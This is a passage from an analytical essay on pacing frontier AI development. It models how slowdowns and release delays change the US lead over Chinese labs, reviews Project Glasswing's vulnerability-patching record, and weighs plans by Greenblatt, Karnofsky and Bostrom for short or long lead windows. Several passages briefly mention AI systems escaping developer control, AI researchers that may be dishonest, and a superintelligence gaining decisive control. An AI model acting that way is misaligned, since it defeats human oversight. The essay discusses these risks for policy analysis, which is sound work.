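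The rule applies to the second step. In the passage Qian quotes, Amodei writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, "unpaced" Chinese projects will pull ahead. So he also wants restrictions on chip sales, better protection against model theft and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The rule allows little of the extra time he wants. In his November follow-up he put the American lead over Chinese rivals at six to 12 months at best, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. An extra year would use up all of that lead, and two years would be at least twice as long as the lead itself.

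### When the follower slows down too

In December 2026 ChinaTalk examined what Chinese laboratories would do if American ones slowed down. It concluded that slowing down would reduce the lead less than many people think, which strengthens the case for American regulation even without an agreement with China.

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and runs at half speed for a year, so it makes six months of normal progress. A follower that doesn't depend on the leader makes 12 months of progress, and the lead falls to one month. If half of the follower's progress depends on the leader, that half also drops to half speed. The follower then runs at three-quarters speed and makes nine months of progress, so the lead falls to four months.

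In general, if *L* is the lead, *S* is how many months of ordinary progress the leader gives up, and *d* is the share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader, then

remaining lead = *L* − (1 − *d*) × *S*.

A leader that runs at half speed for a year loses six months of progress, so *S* is 6. The table shows how the answer changes with the dependent share for a seven-month lead.

| Dependent share | Lead after a year at half speed | Slowdown that uses up the whole lead |
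|---|---|---|
| None | 1 month | 7 months |
| 25% | 2.5 months | 9 months |
| 50% | 4 months | 14 months |
| 75% | 5.5 months | 28 months |
| 100% | 7 months | No limit |

Amodei's rule is the first row. The last row is unrealistic, because Chinese laboratories have their own researchers and make discoveries of their own.

Nobody has measured the dependent share directly, but it can be estimated from how much of the gap copying closes. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American laboratories. Using the higher figures, copying closes half of a 14-month gap. If the leader then gives up six months of progress, the gap without copying shrinks to eight months, and copying still closes half of it, leaving four months, which matches the 50% row.

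By the same reasoning, the gap that would exist without copying is a better limit on how long the leader can slow down than today's lead. A follower cannot pass the leader by copying it, so it catches up only when it could have reached the same point alone. In this example, the leader can therefore slow down by up to 14 months. Estimates of the gap based on compute range from about 10 to 18 months, so a one-year slowdown is probably within the limit and a two-year slowdown is not.

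Giving up 14 months of progress would leave the leader with no lead. To finish three months ahead, it could give up only eight months.

### What could change the result

The follower would not slow down immediately, because a laboratory seven months behind still has seven months of the leader's work to learn from. In the example, the lead would fall to about three months instead of four if the follower kept its full speed for the first three months, and to just over two if it did so for seven. Short slowdowns therefore shorten the lead by nearly as much as Amodei's rule implies.

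The follower's own research could also speed up, for example if the Chinese government pooled its companies' chips or if AI systems did more of the work. If the independent half of its progress ran 1.5 times as fast as before, the follower would make 12 months of progress in the year, and the lead would fall to one month even though the other half had slowed.

A slowdown reduces the lead less if the leading company's research has already sped up. If the leader works at twice its old pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, slowing to half speed only returns it to its old pace. Its lead over a follower still working at that pace would stop growing but would not shrink.

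The result also depends on all the leading laboratories slowing down. If Anthropic slowed and OpenAI did not, Chinese laboratories could keep copying OpenAI. America's lead over China would hardly change, but Anthropic would lose ground to its American rivals. Amodei recognises that the companies need to coordinate, and says some useful forms of coordination raise legal problems and would need government support.

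During a slowdown, the gap in time can grow while the real lead shrinks, so anyone tracking the gap should measure it in score as well. In the example with a half-dependent follower, the lead falls over the year from seven months of ordinary progress to four. But the backward-looking gap, the time since the leader passed the follower's current level, grows from seven months to eight because the leader has been moving slowly.

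### Slowing research

ChinaTalk distinguishes limiting what companies put into research from delaying the release of finished models. Only limiting research inputs slows capability growth, so only that is pacing in the sense used in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which is about when developers build AIs above a given capability level.

Limits on research could cap a company's compute or restrict its use of AI to do AI research. ChinaTalk expects such limits to erase a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the earlier compute formula implies that a leader that gave up half its compute would fall back by about three months. If copying closes half the gap, the lead would shrink by only about a month and a half. This probably understates the loss, because running fewer experiments would also slow algorithmic progress.

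Anthropic has tried a small slowdown on its own, moving the pretraining of its next model from November to January, though Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the delay of at least six weeks was mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

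Six weeks is nearly half of the 90 days that other leading closed laboratories have typically taken to match a record model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research that will make up some of the delay, so it may lose less than six weeks. But Anthropic may also extend the delay if its security work is not far enough along by January.

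Outsiders cannot check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. Anthropic did mention a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. That makes the delay more likely to be real, but it gives little indication of how much progress the company gave up.

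Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models, though work on safety and security is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. If a laboratory finished such a model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep its researchers from using the newest one for about two weeks in every 13, while a 90-day wait would leave them always using the previous model. That model would be three to six months old, which is still slightly better than what a Chinese laboratory seven months behind could build.

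However, the Chinese laboratory might also use other developers' models. ChinaTalk, citing Qian's work, describes a grey market of resellers that give Chinese customers access to Claude through servers abroad. If the leader sold a new model immediately but waited 90 days to use it for its own research, a Chinese laboratory could use it for AI research first.

### Delaying release

Holding back a finished model affects the lead differently, because the leader keeps improving its models at full speed while followers wait longer to copy them. ChinaTalk gives an example in which copying is worth about six months to China. If American laboratories hold their models for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the real gap may not change much.

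In the earlier example, the follower would be 14 months behind on its own, and copying public models closes half of its distance to the best one. If the leader delays every release by six months, the best public model is only eight months ahead of where the follower would be on its own. Copying closes four of those months, so the follower ends up 10 months behind the leader's best private model. Outsiders would see a gap of only four months, because they would compare the follower with the leader's best public model.

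| | No extra delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's gap to the best private model | 7 months | 10 months |
| Follower's gap to the best public model | 7 months | 4 months |

The public gap shrinks while the real one grows, so people who judge by published benchmarks would think China was catching up. The table assumes that followers learn only from public models. But hiring, leaked research and stolen weights would continue, and followers would keep what they had already learned, so the real gap would grow gradually and by less than three months. This is consistent with ChinaTalk's more cautious view that release delays probably preserve the gap and might widen it.

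Anthropic's delay of Claude Mythos is a partial example. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic held the model back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He evidently meant a lead over commercial rivals such as OpenAI, which was already selling GPT-5.5, so this does not show that Anthropic lost any ground to China.

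Delaying release reduces revenue, though ChinaTalk argues that the lost sales would not necessarily go to Chinese companies. It also does not address dangers inside the company. A model that nobody outside can use could still escape its developers' control, and the company could use it to build the next one. The delay gives developers more time to test a model before the public gets it, but it does not delay the model's creation. ChinaTalk suggests both delaying release and slowing research, so that the lead preserved by the first partly makes up for the lead lost by the second.

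### How large a lead would be enough

These calculations assume that governments would slow down if the lead were large enough. Qian doubts this. Several people in Washington told her that the United States needed stricter export controls and measures against distillation before it could be comfortable with pacing, but none of them could say how large a lead that would take.

She thinks the reason is more psychological than technical. People who argue against slowing down often move from the gap in models to other areas where China seems strong, such as talent, electricity, data or the spread of AI through the economy. She argues that many of these strengths are exaggerated and would not matter during a slowdown. For example, of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United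 States, but that does not make up for its lack of chips. Unless people deal with this anxiety directly, she expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

Donald Trump's position seems to fit her description. According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, he opposes slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins". That argument applies to a lead of any size. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, makes a similar complaint about Amodei, asking which capabilities the United States should lead on, by how much and for how long.

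In February 2025, Amodei proposed using export controls to maintain a two-year lead over China and spending part of that time on safeguards, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*. Every gap measured since has been much shorter. In his 2026 essay he says only that the lead should be "as large as possible".

People who want to widen the lead before slowing down have a reasonable reply, because a larger lead does allow a longer slowdown and governments can affect its size. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Slowing down before tightening controls on that access would use up the lead before it was secure.

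But the measures they propose differ in their effects. Better chip controls increase the gap that would exist without copying, and so allow a longer slowdown. Blocking distillation brings the actual lead closer to that gap, but also makes the follower less dependent on the leader. In the example, ending all copying would double the lead from seven months to 14, but the follower would still catch up once the leader had given up 14 months of progress. The leader would be further ahead until then, which is valuable, but it could not slow down for any longer.

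Chip controls also take years to have their full effect. If AI systems take over most AI research in 2027, as some forecasters expect, a government that waited for a much wider lead could miss the period when slowing down would be most useful.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports that Amodei now says the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions, and thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does.

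A government could answer Qian's question by choosing how long it wants to slow down and how much lead it wants left. Suppose it wants an extra year and still wants to be three months ahead afterwards. It would need a nine-month lead if half of China's progress depends on American laboratories, and a 15-month lead if none of it does. The corrected estimate of today's gap, about 11 months, lies between the two. But if China would be only 13 months behind without copying, as IFP estimates, an extra year would leave less than one month of an 11-month lead.

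## What a leader could do with a short or a long window

The lead that remains after any slowing down is only as useful as the work people can finish before it runs out. AI systems already do some of this work, such as finding flaws in software, very quickly, but people still have to check results, install updates, build equipment, pass laws and negotiate.

The table gives durations for some steps of this kind. The patching times come from *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update on its programme for defenders, and the training time is Anson Ho's estimate.

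| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Writing a patch for a serious flaw that AI found in open-source software | 2 weeks on average |
| Usual wait between a patch and publication of the flaw, so that users can update | About 45 days |
| A large training run | About 3 months |
| Grace period for data centres under the November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies | 90 days |
| From the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus to the first authorised Western vaccine | Just under 11 months |
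| From the first American draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to its entry into force | Over 4½ years |

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic began letting organisations that maintain important software use Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

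In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. By July, the partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all severities, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

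Fixing the flaws took longer. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that developers had released just over 9,300 patches by October. If each patch fixed one flaw, that would be about 7% of the total, though one patch can fix several. The article also reports that the partners' figures come from only 33 organisations.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did worse. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Security researchers checked 1,752 of those and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were high or critical. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

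Companies using a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. According to Anthropic, they were this fast because they were fixing their own code and did not have to report each flaw to someone else and wait. The same technology led to fixes in days or in months, depending on who had to make them.

The backlog then grew. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) reports that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 candidates by 22 May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic said on 8 October it had manually reviewed about 6,000 out of more than 29,000. Reviewers checked about 30 a day between those dates, and at that rate the remaining 23,000 would take about two more years.

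By early November the total had reached 37,966, and Anthropic's public register marked 217 flaws as fixed. Only 15 of those fixes had come since September, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells information about software flaws, and Anthropic had warned in May that its count misses some patches that developers release without an announcement. But even if the true number of fixes were several times higher, most of the flaws would still be unfixed.

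Maintainers spent some of their time on reports that did not matter. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, went through 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview also overstated the severity of 13 of the 27 flaws that received official identifiers, and reviewers upheld only one of its eight "critical" ratings. One of the other seven flaws could be exploited only by an attacker who already held a privileged internal credential. A team that fixed flaws in the order of the model's ratings would have spent part of the window on less serious ones.

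### How long the defenders had

OpenAI matched Mythos Preview's first result on the simulated network attack after 16 days. A single open-source patch takes two weeks on average, so hardly any of the patching was complete by then. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months. Ten weeks later, Zhipu began selling GLM-5.3, which scored close to Mythos Preview on one test of attacks. Anthropic acknowledged in late September that similar models had arrived.

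Defenders therefore had about four to six months before an open-weight developer came close, or longer if measured by Epoch's wider set of hacking tests. That was enough time for Mozilla and other large organisations to find and fix many flaws in their own products, but not to fix most of the open-source flaws.

It is harder to say how much of the benefit came from Anthropic's lead. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic agrees that public models can find many flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones. The evidence for a lead in exploiting flaws is stronger. In Anthropic's test on known Firefox crashes, Mythos Preview produced a working attack in 181 of 250 attempts, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. The test left out some of Firefox's defences,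 and nobody outside the company has repeated it. If Schneier is right, defenders could have started much of the work with older models, and Glasswing mostly added money, organisation and urgency.

VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws that it could attribute to Anthropic, and knew of only two that attackers had used. Defenders may have fixed the important ones in time, or attackers may have had little interest in them to begin with.

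### A few weeks

A leader may be only two or three weeks ahead of the nearest closed laboratory. In that time it can take steps that need nobody else's consent, such as delaying a release, limiting its staff's access to the weights, and repairing the software it runs. It can brief governments, though they will have little time to respond. It can also warn companies, which can require a second proof of identity at login and tighten their default network settings without waiting for a patch.

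A leader has to prepare in advance for anything that involves many organisations. Anthropic could name its launch partners on the day it announced Mythos Preview because it had recruited them during the six weeks or more when only its staff had the model.

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a post from April 2025, gives a way to think about this preparation. She calls the time between a frontier model and widely available equivalents an "adaptation buffer", in which society knows what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do and can prepare. The buffer can start before the lead window does, because people may foresee a capability before any model has it:

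time to prepare = warning before the leader has the capability + lead window.

If evaluators see a dangerous capability coming six months before the leader reaches it, and open-weight models follow four months after the leader, defenders have 10 months to prepare. Toner thought in 2025 that this period had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because tests showed that the capability was close. Governments that started work then would have had more than a year and a half by the end of 2026.

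She supports short delays in the spread of dangerous models, but not trying to prevent it forever. Matching a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper, so a permanent ban would have to cover ever smaller computers, becoming more intrusive and less effective. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly urged governments to work on adaptation as well as on limiting what models can do.

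Toner's proposal depends on good forecasts. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, so anyone who had planned by the trend would have had about seven months less warning than expected. She also doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years, and she does not propose it as a solution to AI systems that escape human control.

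### One to three months

Leading closed laboratories have taken a median of about three months to match each other's record models, which is about the length of one large training run. With a lead that short, a developer that found a dangerous fault in its model could train a corrected version once, but it would not have time to test that version and train again if it found another fault.

In a short window, software companies could release a round of fixes, and devices that update automatically would get them. Governments could use powers they already have. For instance, BIS's rule on remote access to chips took effect within days of its announcement, while a bill on the same subject was still waiting in the Senate months after the House passed it.

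A few months is probably too little time to make powerful AI systems reliably safe. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about a plan for an international slowdown concludes that this problem is probably solvable, "but not in three months".

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research set out four plans in 2025, ordered by how much time and political will there is to deal with AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Plan A relies on a strong international agreement to slow down. In Plan B, the American government makes it a priority to lengthen its companies' lead. In Plan C, only the leading company is willing to act, and it uses its own lead to work on the problem. In Plan D, the company is mostly unwilling to do this, and a small group of its staff does what it can.

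Plan C fits a window of months. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of that roadmap, considers when a responsible leader that can slow down for several months should do so. It usually recommends waiting until AI systems are just capable enough to take over safety research from people, then using the time to make that handover safe. Slowing down earlier, when the company may be about to lose the ability to control a smarter system, would reduce the danger at that stage but leave less time for the handover.

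This replaces the very large task of making every future system safe with the smaller one of establishing that one set of AI researchers is trustworthy. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* has a similar end point, at which the company has automated its safety work and its human technical staff can retire. Another end point is a coordinated pause of, for example, more than four months.

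Even the smaller task may not fit in the window. AI systems could produce safety research much faster than people can check it, just as Mythos Preview found software flaws much faster than people could check them. In Glasswing, a person could reproduce a flaw to see whether it was real. There may be no test as clear for whether an AI system doing the research is honest, so checking could take longer.

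### Six to twelve months

The best-known plan for a window of this length is Holden Karnofsky's *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022). He imagines a company, Magma, that expects to build transformative AI within a year. Magma has "more than 6 months, but less than 2 years" before there is much chance of anyone else deploying a comparable system. Karnofsky assumes this interval rather than estimating it.

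Before Magma has a system that is both powerful and safe, Karnofsky wants it to concentrate on four things:

- making its systems behave as intended
- protecting the weights from thieves and from its own AI systems
- making deals with other companies so that they feel less pressure to race
- publishing evidence about the dangers and about which safety methods work

Once it has such a system, Magma uses it to strengthen defences around the world and keeps improving it, so that careless developers stay behind. An international agency monitors other projects. If that is not enough, the agency asks governments to shut dangerous projects down, using military threats if necessary.

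Karnofsky does not say how long each task would take, and he notes that the whole process could outlast the window. Magma plans to keep renewing its lead rather than finish one bounded task and stop.

His interval is longer than the lead of about three months that an American company normally has over its closest American rivals, but it matches the corrected estimate of the lead over Chinese laboratories, about nine to 13 months. A company in Magma's position today would therefore have to make the deals with its American competitors first, or it would not have time for the rest of the plan.

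Six to 12 months would allow several rounds of patching and two to four large training runs in a row, so a developer could correct a model, test it and correct it again. Toner's examples of what governments could do include stockpiling masks and teaching the operators of power and water systems what to expect. The Covid-19 vaccines suggest that scientists could produce a vaccine against a newly identified virus in that time, but vaccinating most of the world took much longer. Operators would probably not have replaced old control equipment in power stations by then, and Congress might or might not have passed a law.

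### One to three years

Chinese laboratories have not been this far behind on Epoch's index since 2024. Anthropic expects a lead this large in 2028 only if the United States acts much more firmly on chips and distillation.

With a long window, governments could do things that need new institutions. IFP proposes 23 measures, including a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and a data centre that outsiders can fully verify. The data centre matters because two countries that agree to slow down need a way to check that neither is secretly training a larger model. IFP also wants the United States to use its existing talks with China to prepare such checks. It chose measures that would be worth having even if AI research turns out to be hard to automate.

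Software companies could rewrite old programs in languages that rule out whole classes of flaws, which would be better than patching flaws one by one. Anthropic suggests using Mythos-class models for this. Drug developers could work on treatments that act against many viruses, though trials might take most of the window.

Three years could still be too short for a treaty. The Soviet Union and the United States took almost three years to get from the first American draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to signature, even though inspection methods for nuclear material already existed. New chip factories also take years to build. The international slowdown plan that Rodriguez and Cox describe pauses only in the mid-2030s, with AI that outperforms the top human experts. People who think safety research needs that long would not be reassured by any lead that one country could plausibly hold.

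### Bostrom's case for a decisive lead

A leader who is years ahead might also be able to prevent rivals from ever catching up, which would be a decisive strategic advantage in Nick Bostrom's sense. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argues that the chance of gaining such an advantage depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, compared with the gap between competitors. If this transition takes hours or days, the first project will probably finish it before a second one begins. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it takes months or years, either could happen.

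To judge the distance between competitors, Bostrom compiled a table of races for strategically important technologies. The dates below cover five of those races.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Fusion bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
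| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 23 days |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

The gaps run from weeks to a few years, so a change that took only days would have fitted inside any of them. Like gaps in AI, they depend on definitions. The Soviet device of 1953 got only part of its energy from fusion. If only a modern two-stage bomb counts, the gap is three years, because the Soviet Union did not test one until November 1955.

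The American atomic monopoly is the most important case, because the United States alone had a uniquely destructive weapon for four years and did not take over the world. It had few bombs at first, about nine in mid-1946 and 13 a year later, and the monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Spies helped Soviet scientists copy the American design. In July 1949 the CIA still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month.

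Bostrom thinks the United States might have been able to turn its nuclear monopoly into lasting control. He points to the risks and costs of war, moral restraint and disagreement within governments as reasons it did not try, and argues that a superintelligent AI with a single goal might have none of them. His argument is reasonable for an AI that acts for itself, but weaker for a company, whose staff may object and whose government could take control of it.

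Another objection is that a lead in one technology does not bring a lead in everything else. When only the United States had the bomb, it had too few bombs and no reliable way to deliver them across the whole Soviet Union. A developer of transformative AI might have excellent weapon designs but no factories to build them. Bostrom would reply that a sufficiently capable AI could find ways around such limits, a claim nobody can test in advance.

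Rivals could also sabotage the leader's project before it can use its advantage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter each other from seeking a decisive lead by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close. Data centres are large and hard to hide, so a leader that took two years to turn its advantage into weapons would be exposed to attack throughout that time.

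### Whether gradual progress could be enough

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a group could gain a decisive lead without the sudden change that Bostrom's case relies on. Even if AI advances gradually and the whole economy speeds up with it, a group that stays slightly ahead and keeps its discoveries private could end up with a very large technological advantage, because a lead of a given length covers more progress when progress is faster.

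Aschenbrenner's example of the Gulf War gives a rough idea of the technological lead needed for a decisive victory. He estimates that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology in 1991, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. To make 20 to 30 years of progress during an 11-month lead, the leader would have to move about 22 to 33 times as fast as normal. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was about twice the normal speed, which would produce less than two years of progress in 11 months. The AI Futures Project's figure of 25 times would be enough, but it describes research on AI algorithms with 1,000 times as much labour, and new weapons also need testing and manufacture.

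Kokotajlo's argument has other weak points. Rivals with similar AI systems could also imitate faster, which would shorten the lead in calendar time. A group that hides its discoveries gives up the income from selling them, while everyone else can still trade and share ideas. The rest of the world combined also usually has more resources than any one leader.

Kokotajlo asked for examples of companies or research projects that were about three or more years ahead of their nearest competitors. He excluded niche technologies that nobody else wanted to develop, and was most interested in cases that involved AI or in which being ahead helped the leader extend its lead. No frontier AI developer has had a lead that long so far, since even GPT-4's lead over Chinese models lasted little more than a year.

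ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines are a better example. The company sold its first production models in the 2010s, and China's own probably won't be ready until after 2030. ASML's former competitor Nikon tried to develop the technology and gave up. So a lead can last more than a decade, even in a field that others badly want to enter. But ASML's lead has not made it dominant more widely, since it depends on suppliers in several countries and the Dutch government decides where it may sell.

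### When an early lead lasts

RAND's 2026 model covers economic rather than military dominance, and does not require a leader to be years ahead. It tracks the gaps between two economies in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Reinvested profits and data from wider use widen these gaps, and the spread of technology narrows them.

A simplified version shows how small differences can determine whether a lead shrinks or grows. Suppose the leader's economy is 10% ahead. Each year, the spread of technology closes 30% of the gap, while the leader's extra data and profits add 20% to it. The gap then shrinks by a tenth each year and is 3.5% after 10 years. If the extra data and profits add 40% instead, the gap grows by a tenth each year and reaches 26% after 10 years. These numbers are invented, but RAND's simulations found a similar kind of threshold between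 shrinking and growing leads.

The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that developers can deploy it reliably, and it leaves out misuse and loss of control. It also holds saving rates fixed, though a country that saw itself falling behind would probably invest more. RAND describes the results as conditional on these assumptions, not as forecasts.

The follower's response also depends on where the leader's advantage comes from. According to RAND, the follower gains most by acting while the gap is still small. If the advantage comes from widespread use and reinvested profits, the follower can still intervene to delay or avoid permanent dominance. If it comes from AI that rapidly improves itself, intervention generally does little once that process has started. RAND therefore advises governments to watch how fast a leader is deploying AI, how much it is investing in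 hardware and how much its models improve through use, because a response could come too late to work if governments wait for clear proof of dominance.
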